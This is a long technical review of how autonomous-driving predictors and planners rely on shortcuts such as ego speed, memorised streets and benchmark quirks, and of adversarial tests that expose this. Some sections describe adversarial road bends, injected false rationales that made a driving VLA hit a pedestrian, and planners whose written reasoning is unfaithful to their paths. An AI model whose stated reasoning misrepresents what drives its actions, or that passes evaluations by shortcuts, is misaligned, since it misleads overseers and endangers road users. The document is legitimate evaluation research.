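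In a milder test that removed equal numbers of causal and non-causal road users, the absolute change was 0.145 metres for causal road users and 0.051 metres for non-causal ones. The models therefore responded more to causal road users, and a large part of the headline figure came from how many road users were removed at once.

### Objections to the labels and the deletions

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, argue that the test is biased, for two reasons.

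The labels miss indirect effects. At the junction, the cyclist swings out because of the parked van, and the ego vehicle slows because of the cyclist. A labeller might mark only the cyclist. Deleting the van then removes the cyclist's reason to swing out and the ego vehicle's reason to slow. A model is right to change its forecast in this case, but the test counts the change against it. The original instructions made this more likely because they didn't require labellers to reason about chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers only had to mark the one directly in front.

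The other problem is that labellers judged road users one at a time, while the main test deletes them together. A driver passing twenty parked cars wouldn't react if one vanished, but might speed up or move over if they all did. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians and found that removing more than two of a pedestrian's "non-causal" neighbours often changed that pedestrian's path.

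A simulator can replay a scene with one nearby road user removed, which makes it possible to measure that neighbour's true effect and compare it with the effect a model predicted. Across six models, the average error was 0.02–0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33–0.72 for directly causal ones. The paper concludes that recent models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their bigger weakness is underestimating the effect of relevant ones, especially those whose influence passes through another road user.

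The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. By definition, a non-causal neighbour in this dataset has a true effect close to zero, so a model that ignored every neighbour would predict those effects almost perfectly. The simulated scenes also had about 13 pedestrians each, of whom only 1.3 on average were non-causal. In Waymo's recordings, the great majority of road users are irrelevant, which gives a model more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Rahimi and colleagues themselves warn that limiting what each simulated pedestrian can see may produce unnatural paths.

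Given these objections, the 25–38% range doesn't measure how much the models rely on spurious correlations, because it also includes legitimate reactions and the effects of unusually empty streets. But some of the original finding doesn't depend on perfect labels. Deleting a handful of irrelevant road users still changed minADE by 8–16%, and the group objection is weaker there. A predicted right turn on a straight road is wrong regardless of who else is present. The disagreement among Jost and colleagues' retrained models doesn't depend on labels.

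When Jost and colleagues repeated the deletion test on MTR and EDA, removing non-causal road users changed minADE by 12.7% and 17.0%, respectively, and removing causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The gap between the two deletions is much larger than for the six models from 2022, where both had nearly the same effect. The difference may come from the models or from the training set-up, since Jost and colleagues used only a fifth of the dataset.

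### Bending the road

An earlier test left the road users in place and changed the map. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took recorded scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami and added bends to the road ahead. Each point of the map moves sideways according to

s̃ = (s_x, s_y + f(s_x − b))

where s_x is the distance ahead of the vehicle, s_y is the sideways position, and f is the shape of the bend. f is zero for negative values and b is 5 metres, so the road stays as it was until 5 metres ahead. In one example, the road shifts 2 metres sideways over the next 10 metres and then runs straight at an angle of about 31 degrees.

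A bend is a fair test only if a car could drive through it, so the experimenters capped the vehicle's speed at √(μgR), where μ is the road's friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius of the tightest part of the bend. For a radius of 20 metres, the cap is 11.7 metres per second, or 42 km/h. If the recorded car was going faster, they slowed its past motion to match. They then searched through bends of different shapes and kept the one that sent the most predicted points off the road.

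On the original scenes, three leading models predicted a path that left the road in 1–2% of cases. On the altered scenes, WIMP did so in 63% of cases, LaneGCN in 66% and DATF in 82%. A simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed at 0%, so the roads were drivable and the map contained enough information to stay on them.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the learned models relied on the vehicle's past motion, which in most recordings is enough to tell where it will go next. This would resemble the copycat problem in planners. Past motion gives no hint of a bend that starts just ahead. After further training on altered scenes, LaneGCN's rate fell from 66% to 46%.

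These are worst-case figures. With only the gentlest bends, LaneGCN left the road in 8% of scenes. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averages over the different bends instead of picking the worst. Wayformer's off-road score on one dataset still rose sixfold in that test, from a very low 0.68 to 4.16. Bahari and colleagues also found similar-looking real roads in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN failed. These examples show that such roads exist, but not how common they are.

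The weakness has persisted in newer models. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, reran the test on the HPTR model, and its off-road rate rose from 1.5% to 66%. They then rebuilt the model to output only paths between the left and right edges of the permitted road, and the rate fell to 1%. This fix doesn't depend on the network having learned the right cue, but the map must be correct.

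### From a changed forecast to unsafe driving

In all of these tests, the experimenter changes part of the input and checks whether the forecast changes. If that part was irrelevant, a different forecast is direct evidence that the model depends on it. But no planner acts on the forecast, so the tests don't measure the effect on driving.

Roelofs and colleagues' appendix includes one measure more closely related to safety, the overlap rate, which is how often a predicted path runs into the space of another road user. Deleting the non-causal road users barely changed it. The rate went from 0.188 to 0.191 for MultiPath++, and it rose by no more than about 0.011 for any of the six models. Forecasts can evidently change a good deal without producing many more predicted collisions, although an average could easily miss a few dangerous scenes.

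In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly with a closed-loop test. They randomly removed surrounding vehicles while planners trained on Waymo's recordings drove in a simulator. The planners did worse on an empty road, where driving should be easiest. Jeon and colleagues interpret this as spurious reliance on other vehicles, though an empty road may again be unfamiliar to the planners. They also examined the planners' internal representations in near-collisions and found that information about where the critical vehicle would go often appeared too late. This fits Rahimi and colleagues' view that models underestimate the road users who matter.

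Deleting irrelevant road users can't show whether a model fails to respond to relevant ones. A model that ignored everyone would pass the test but miss a cyclist who mattered. On one of Roelofs and colleagues' measures, Wayformer's forecasts changed the least of the models tested, both when irrelevant road users were deleted and when relevant ones were.

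## Tests that blank the cameras or change the speed reading

For a planner that uses cameras, blanking the whole image or giving it a false speed is easier than deleting one road user. In 2023, two groups used such tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. At the time, researchers ranked end-to-end planners largely by two open-loop scores on nuScenes, L2 error and *collision rate*, which is the share of planned paths that overlap the recorded position of another road user. Newer benchmarks have since replaced both scores, partly because of these groups' findings.

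### A planner with no cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network, AD-MLP, on only 21 input numbers. Twelve gave the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six gave its current velocity and acceleration, and three encoded a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. AD-MLP's average L2 error was 0.29 metres. VAD, a camera-based planner from the same year that also received ego status, had an error of 0.37 metres.

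With only the recent path as input, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command contains part of the answer, because researchers derive it from the car's later movement in the recording. If the car moves more than 2 metres to the left over the next three seconds, the command is "turn left".

AD-MLP had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference was only two or three of 4,819 samples. The measure was also too coarse to show whether such a small difference was real. It checked for overlaps on a grid of half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything.

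AD-MLP showed that a planner could earn a leading L2 score on nuScenes with no view of the road. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and expected camera-based planners to be much safer. AD-MLP's score did not show whether those planners were using their cameras, so the planners themselves had to be tested.

### What blank images and false speeds did to VAD

Li, Yu and colleagues ran that test in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They first rebuilt the camera-free network without the recent path, because in an open-loop test a human driver produced that path, not the planner. This version, Ego-MLP, receives only velocity, acceleration, heading and the command. They also measured how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, and checked for collisions on a finer grid of 10-centimetre squares. UniAD in the table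 is another camera-based planner from 2023.

| Planner | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

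The planners with cameras matched Ego-MLP on L2 error only when they also received ego status. Without it, both did worse than a rule that continues straight at the current speed. UniAD without ego status had nearly three times the L2 error of Ego-MLP but crossed the road edge a third less often, so it was evidently using its cameras to follow the road.

Li and colleagues then took the published VAD model, left its weights alone and altered its inputs.

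| Change to VAD's input | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Simulated rain on the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading 1.5 times too high | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| Speed reading set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 9.38% | 27.0% |

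With blank images, VAD detected no objects and no lane markings, yet its L2 error rose by only 9 centimetres. It went on producing plausible paths, whereas a driver who couldn't see would brake. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the plan stayed almost the same without the input that should have determined it. The cameras still helped, because without them the collision rate rose by almost two thirds and the road-edge rate by half, both from low starting points.

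The false-speed results are harder to interpret. A planner has to use its speed, because a car moving at half the speed will cover about half the distance in the next three seconds. VAD's errors closely fit this pattern, as halving the reading produced about half the error that zeroing it did. A large change in the plan is therefore expected when the reading changes. VAD's fault was that it didn't use its images, which still showed how fast the scene was going by, to reject a reading of 100 metres per second (360 km/h). *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar behaviour in general vision-language models. Given a wrong speed along with the images, they scored below a random-guessing reference when asked to judge the car's speed.

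Li and colleagues answer "yes and no" to the question of whether ego status (the car's speed, acceleration and heading) is all a planner needs. It was enough for a leading score on nuScenes, but a car can't drive safely on it alone. Ego status is still a legitimate input that ought to help, so removing it from every planner would be a mistake.

### How a low L2 error can coexist with unused cameras

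Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the nuScenes data as driving straight, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually close to what the driver did.

Ego status also carries traces of what the human driver saw. Suppose the driver at our junction notices the cyclist and starts to brake. Half a second later, the acceleration reading is already negative, and a planner can forecast further braking from that number without detecting a cyclist. The cameras are indispensable only in the short interval between the cyclist becoming relevant and the driver reacting. (This is the copycat problem seen from the side of the test score.)

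Those intervals have little weight in an average. In an invented test of 100 scenes, the driver carries on as before in 95 and reacts to something that has just come into view in the other five. A planner that extrapolates from exact speed readings misses by 0.3 metres in the ordinary scenes and 3 metres in the other five, for an average of 0.435 metres. A planner that responds to the road scene but has to estimate its own speed from images misses by 0.4 metres in the ordinary scenes and 1 metre in the other five, for an average of 0.43 metres. The averages are nearly the same, although the first planner's error is three times as large in the five scenes where someone could get hurt.

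L2 error also penalises harmless mistakes. If a planner misjudges its speed by 0.4 metres per second, its planned position will be off by 1.2 metres after three seconds, even on an empty road. This probably explains much of why UniAD and VAD scored so badly without ego status.

Training also encourages reliance on ego status, because imitation minimises much the same distance that the test measures. Once ego status has brought the error down, the images can reduce it only a little further. When Li and colleagues gave ego status to their own simple camera-based planner, training converged very quickly. The planner's internal map of its surroundings then responded mostly to the area immediately around and behind the car, while the version without ego status responded to the road ahead. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame designs that mix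 ego status into the image features early.

Developers who follow these scores can make a planner worse. Adding a map-reading task to the same simple planner raised its L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres but lowered its road-edge rate from 4.26% to 2.60% and its collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only 13% of the test scenes, so the average hid the gain. Conversely, an optional step in UniAD that adjusts the finished path to avoid other road users lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

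### Measuring reliance on objects that can't matter

Blanking every camera tests whether the images affect the plan at all. Guo and colleagues used a method called CADET to test whether SparseDrive's plan depends on particular objects. They removed road users one at a time from the model's internal representation and divided the change in the plan after each removal by the largest change in that frame. The result is the object's influence, I, which lies between 0 and 1.

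A hand-built rule then estimates whether the object could physically affect the car:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object is there, π is how far the object or its projected motion overlaps the car's path, τ is the urgency (close to 1 if a collision is imminent and 0 if none is coming), and ω is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The reliance score is

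PCR = I × (1 − ρ)

with a further term for influence that varies between weather or road conditions, which a single frame can't supply. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the score is set to zero so that a relevant object can't be flagged. CADET flags anything that scores above 0.5.

Suppose deleting the cyclist at the junction changes the plan by 5%, and deleting a car in the supermarket car park changes it by 3%. The cyclist's influence is then 1 and the parked car's is 0.6. The cyclist has a ρ of perhaps 0.7, which protects it from being flagged. The parked car has a ρ of 0, so its score is 0.6 and CADET flags it.

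Guo and colleagues tested CADET on 400 artificial scenes, using a mock planner they had built to brake for roadside mailboxes and billboards. CADET found 89% of these planted dependencies, and 95% of its flags were correct. When every object with high influence was flagged, without the physical rule, only 34% of the flags were correct.

The 9.5-fold difference in influence in SparseDrive was measured on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected road users. Deleting a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. But deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a relevant one.

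That last comparison is between the maximum for irrelevant road users and the average for relevant ones. Each frame had about 50 road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will be well above their average even if nothing is wrong. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant road user in each frame. The average for relevant road users also comes from few cases, since one breakdown in the paper counts only 64 of them across all the frames. The result still shows that some irrelevant objects change SparseDrive's plan, but it's weak evidence of how often this happens or how dangerous the changes are.

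When Guo and colleagues masked the flagged objects, SparseDrive's L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. They conclude that L2 error can't detect a change in what a planner relies on. The simpler explanation is that the plans hardly changed, as the paper reports, so any measure of distance would have stayed about the same. The nuScenes experiments with blank images are much stronger evidence against L2 error.

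The physical rule has its own weaknesses. Because ρ is multiplied by the detector's confidence, the rule treats objects that are hard to see as less relevant. A car pulling out from behind the delivery van might be detected with a confidence of only 0.3. If its overlap with the path is 0.6 and its class weight is 1, ρ is 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.2 for "irrelevant". If the car is also the most influential object in the frame, its score is 0.82, and masking would remove it from the planner's input. Dividing by the largest change also causes a problem on an otherwise empty road, where a distant parked car will have an influence of 1 however little it changes the plan.

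CADET also covers only the road users that the detector found. It does not alter ego status, so a planner could pass the audit while basing most of its plan on the speed reading.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Two benchmarks released in 2024 have largely taken over from L2 error in new work. NAVSIM leaves out recorded scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The planner sees one moment and proposes a four-second path, and a simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the score as

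PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

Recall the two plans at the junction with the same L2 error of 2 metres. If Plan A's overtaking manoeuvre hits the cyclist, NC is 0 and so is the whole score. If Plan B, which stays behind the cyclist, makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless, it scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. (Published scores multiply this by 100.)

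Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with 220 short routes built around 44 kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction and averaged over the routes. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle (a penalty of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 on that route.

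Wang and colleagues compared published results to see which open-loop scores predict the closed-loop Bench2Drive driving score. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the driving score was −0.36 for L2 error across seven planners, too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.90 for the NAVSIM score across eight. The NAVSIM score is the better guide, although eight planners are few, and newer ones may simply do better on every measure.

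Some rankings also reversed between the two benchmarks. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM, with the best collision record of the eight, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that slow driving is reported separately in the version of the driving score used for this comparison, so the cause remains unclear.

### Driving from memory

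A network that receives only ego status does much worse on NAVSIM than it did on nuScenes. It scores 66.4, while leading camera-based planners score above 93 and human drivers score 94.8. For a while, the problem seemed to be solved.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) returned to this question in *Driving on Memory* with a stronger camera-free planner. They took DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, and replaced its camera view of the test scene with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features carry information about lanes, crossings and how busy a place tends to be, but not about who is there now or whether the light is red. They then retrained the planner on these inputs.

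| Input to DrivoR | NAVSIM, version 1 | NAVSIM, version 2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, a planner that had no view of the current traffic came within three points of the score of the same planner with cameras. Version 2 was meant to be harder, with road users who react and a second round of tests from shifted starting points.

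Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner with memories stopped correctly at a red light or a crossing. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began. The planner got the braking from the ego status and the crossing from memory, so it only had to keep slowing down for four seconds. It also drove more cautiously in places that are usually busy, which avoids many collisions but slightly reduces progress. So ego status still reveals the human driver's reaction on NAVSIM, but a planner now also needs information about the road layout to benefit from it.

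As with AD-MLP, this finding is about the benchmark. It means that a score of 91 on NAVSIM is not evidence that a planner reacts to other road users. DrivoR may respond well to traffic when its cameras are on, but the experiment didn't test that.

Bench2Drive was much harder to drive from memory. Every route starts with the car standing still, so the first ego status contains no useful information, and the routes last far longer than four seconds. Even so, the planner with memories completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five in which a car merges from a slip road, because the planner had learned to always slow down there.

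Closed-loop testing doesn't always show a gap this large. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, the planner scored 36.4 with cameras and 32.2 with memories. The scores are probably close because the routes are mostly straight and have little traffic that needs a response. On RealEngine, another closed-loop simulator, memories reduced the score from 88.2 to 72.3. When the experimenters inserted road users who weren't in the recording, the drop was larger, from 53.8 with cameras to 28.1 with memories. RealEngine has only a few dozen scenes, but the larger drop makes sense because neither the ego status nor a memory of the street can reveal a road user who was never there before.

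### Faults in the closed-loop test itself

A planner's closed-loop score can also reflect driving done by other software. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the software that Bench2Drive provides for turning a planned path into steering. Under certain conditions, this software discards the planner's steering and steers toward the next target point on the route. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames.

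When UniAD and VAD were rerun on a standard subset of ten routes with the override off, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score stayed at about 52. A planner that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point scored 48.6, within five points of both UniAD and VAD under the default settings.

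Bench2Drive cited AD-MLP's low score, 18.1 on the full set of 220 routes, as a sign that planners can't do well on its test without seeing the road. The constant-speed result weakens that argument, although ten routes are a small sample. The useful cue here is the target point rather than the ego status, but a planner can use either without seeing the traffic. Stronger planners score much higher, with several above 80 on the full set.

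The test software also created a distribution shift. The target point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but typically 65 metres ahead when UniAD was tested. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still (correlation 0.97), so planners that got stuck appeared to give the smoothest ride.

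Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score based on real recordings and one from a reactive closed-loop test, since each misses faults that the other can expose. The camera-free score should be reported alongside both, because only the margin above it can count as evidence that a planner uses its camera input. DrivoR's margin on NAVSIM is 2.6 points. Developers don't always measure this margin. *S2Planner* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 88 but says a baseline using only ego status is still needed to show what the cameras contributed.

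## Tests of planners that explain their decisions in words

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) offered a possible way to avoid planners' reliance on ego status and familiar streets. A VLA's language model has learned from text and images far beyond driving, so it may recognise a fallen tree even if no driving recording contains one. It can also write a rationale before producing a path, and developers hoped the rationale would guide the path.

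NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of the same name that first writes its rationale. A separate path generator then refines random noise into a path, using the images, the car's recent motion and the rationale. Because the generator also has the images and motion, it can produce a path without relying on the rationale.

### The developer's results

NVIDIA trained three versions of a small model on the same driving clips. One learned to output only a path, another also named the manoeuvre, and the third wrote a full rationale. The table gives minADE for the best of six paths over six seconds.

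| Output | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Manoeuvre and path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Rationale and path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Rationales helped more in hard scenes, as NVIDIA had hoped, but about half of that gain came from naming the manoeuvre. In 75 difficult closed-loop simulations, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% (± 3) to 11% (± 2). Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (± 3) to 3% (± 2), a change too small to distinguish from chance. NVIDIA also tested the model on city streets, where it produced a plan in 99 milliseconds.

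Training with rationales improved the paths, but these results don't show that the model uses its rationale when it drives. Learning to write about cyclists and vans could improve the model's internal representation of a scene even if the path generator did not use the finished rationale. The training rationales were also reconstructed by an automatic labeller, which searched the two seconds before each decision for causes and used the following six seconds to determine what the driver had decided.

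In a later experiment, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward good rationales. The rationales' average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85.

### Matched scenes with and without an obstacle

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, Alpamayo-1.5, on one of the simplest hazards in driving, a stationary object in the car's lane. They built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same street, rendering and recent ego-vehicle motion, but only one had an object 8–30 metres ahead. The model therefore could not infer the obstacle from the car's speed history.

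The model produced six paths for each scene. In scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the paths entered the area of road the obstacle occupied. At six other sites, 65.0% did.

Such a path has three possible causes. The model's internal representation may not include the obstacle, the path generator may be unable to produce a stop, or the model may represent the obstacle and be able to produce a stop, but the representation may have too little effect on the plan. Better cameras might help in the first case, but they would do little for a model that already represents the obstacle.

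To find out whether the model encodes the obstacle, Cercola and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal image features. It separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle than to a randomly chosen empty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The obstacle was therefore almost always detectable from the model's features, yet the plans still ran into it in the scenes where it was 8–12 metres away. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information.

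### Forcing a stop

To test whether the model could produce a stop, the experimenters left its weights alone and altered the steps that turn noise into a path:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v(x_k) − η_k ∇E(x_k)

Here x_k is the unfinished path after k steps, v(x_k) is the change the network proposes, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point. ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it pulls the path back, and η_k sets the strength of the pull. The stopping point is

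d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half its length, L allows for the front of the ego vehicle, and b is a safety margin. If the van's centre is 25 metres ahead, ℓ is 3 metres, L is 4 and b is 1, the path should end after 17 metres.

With this correction, the share of paths entering the footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. About a quarter of the original failures may therefore be weak evidence about the model, but the rest were avoidable, since the generator could produce a stop with the correction.

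This fix used the obstacle's exact distance and length, which the simulator supplied. A real car would have to estimate them and decide when to apply the correction. Cercola and colleagues tried using the model's own image features for both tasks. At sites new to the estimator, their best version reduced the rate from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using exact geometry. But it stopped working in a different simulator with more realistic images. After retraining there, it could distinguish vehicles from empty road but was worse at distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones. On the road, it might brake for ordinary traffic.

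### What controls the planned speed

The experimenters removed or replaced one input at a time on recorded clips and measured how far the planned path moved. For distance along the road, which reflects planned speed, removing the car's motion history had about ten times the effect of blanking the cameras. On clips that NVIDIA had flagged as long-tail events, such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio was about 12. Replacing the rationale with one from elsewhere had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

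Some of this reliance on speed is legitimate, as in the false-speed tests on VAD, so the 12-fold ratio alone doesn't show that the planner uses a shortcut. The matched scenes are better evidence because their speed histories were the same and only the need to brake differed.

In those scenes, the car is travelling at normal speed 8 metres from an obstacle. A careful driver would rarely get into that situation, so the model may have failed only because the situation was unfamiliar. To check this, Cercola and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real recordings as three-dimensional scenes. They made a vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle stop at a place it had passed through in the recording. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the other vehicle drove on, but still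 made contact in 13 of the 24. With the exact-geometry correction switched on throughout, it made no contact in any scene and typically stopped with 18 metres to spare.

In another test, the obstacle was a vehicle placed 40 metres ahead. Front-end collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although the model controlled the approach and could have stopped in time by braking at no more than 1.4 m/s².

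### Why recorded drives hide the failure

In 273 ordinary recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's paths entered the object's footprint. Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required the driver to brake. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of what the model does when it has to stop.

Recordings of the dangerous case are rare because human drivers avoid getting into it. Suppose the delivery van blocks the whole lane. A human driver starts slowing 40 metres away and is at walking pace by 15 metres, so a planner can stop behind the van just by continuing the recorded braking. The dangerous case is the one in which the car is 15 metres away and still at full speed, and Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes.

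A planner that brakes late puts itself in this situation, so the situation need not be rare for the planner even though it is rare in human driving. Recordings also can't show what would have happened on the same street at the same speed without the van, so the matched scenes were built to make that comparison.

All the hazards in the study were artificial, so 58.1% and 13 in 24 are not crash rates. The study also tested the model alone, while a production car may have a separate system that checks the path. Senna, a VLA that outputs decisions instead of paths, had the same problem as Alpamayo-1.5. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

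### Rewriting the rationale

If a rationale governs the plan, changing its meaning should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four VLAs using real recordings. They changed the decision in the text (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), replaced the text with dots, or deleted it. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, since any new wording might slightly change the model's output.

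Changing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average, which is 19% of the 3.28 metres it moved when the cameras were blanked. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its content had about 3%.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object given as the reason for a model's decision. The new rationales no longer cited the object, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new rationale.

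Even without any editing, the rationale and the path often did not match. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. This measure understates how well Alpamayo's paths match its rationales, which often describe small nudges. A car can nudge right around a van and still end up to the left of where it started if the road bends left.

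In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link between the planner's rationales and its driving. They had Alpamayo-1.5 drive along an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replaced its rationales with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo-1.5 had travelled 20 metres less than usual. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four runs. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect and Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time.

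The text can therefore control the plan when the images have little influence on it. CARLA's images are unlike the real ones Alpamayo trained on, which probably weakens the effect of the cameras, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits. This mismatch may explain why the rationale had less influence on real recordings. The result also shows that when rationales govern the plan, a false one can cause a crash.

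It is harder to explain why the unaltered model always stopped for the stopped car in this study when it often failed to in the other. In Uber's scenarios, the self-driving car started 50–60 metres away, at no more than 8.5 metres per second, and tended to slow to a crawl well before the obstacle. It sometimes got stuck on empty roads because of obstacles that weren't there. Driving this hesitantly could prevent collisions even if the model didn't respond reliably to the obstacle, but there were only four runs per condition.

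ORION's results show that a planner's words can agree with its actions even when the meaning of the words doesn't guide those actions. Its rationales matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did in most of the scenarios. But when Nguyen and colleagues took a rationale that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the shuffled text reduced the distance travelled by 0.43 metres, compared with 0.44 for the original. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The text was influencing the path through some learned pattern unrelated to its meaning. The rationale and the path probably agreed because both depended on the same images.

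### Questions about cause and effect

A model might understand a scene even if its written rationale is a poor guide to its plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this understanding with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and sorts the objects in each scene into three groups. At our junction, the cyclist would be "active", because removing the cyclist would change how the car drives. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be "dormant", because one step could make them matter. The cars in the supermarket car park would be "distractors".

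Of the 13 models tested, the general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 did best, answering 70.6% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would give 45.8%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Alpamayo is built on a Cosmos-Reason model, so training it to drive may have removed some of the general knowledge that was the reason for using a language model. That loss isn't inevitable, because another model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general model it was built on.

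A model can score below chance for reasons other than poor understanding. The test counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong, and Alpamayo was trained mainly to write rationales for its own driving, not to answer quiz questions.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with error in the planned path (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the lowest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Accuracy on the questions is therefore poor evidence of good planning. With only 13 models, though, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation, and it doesn't measure whether any one model plans better in scenes where it answers correctly.

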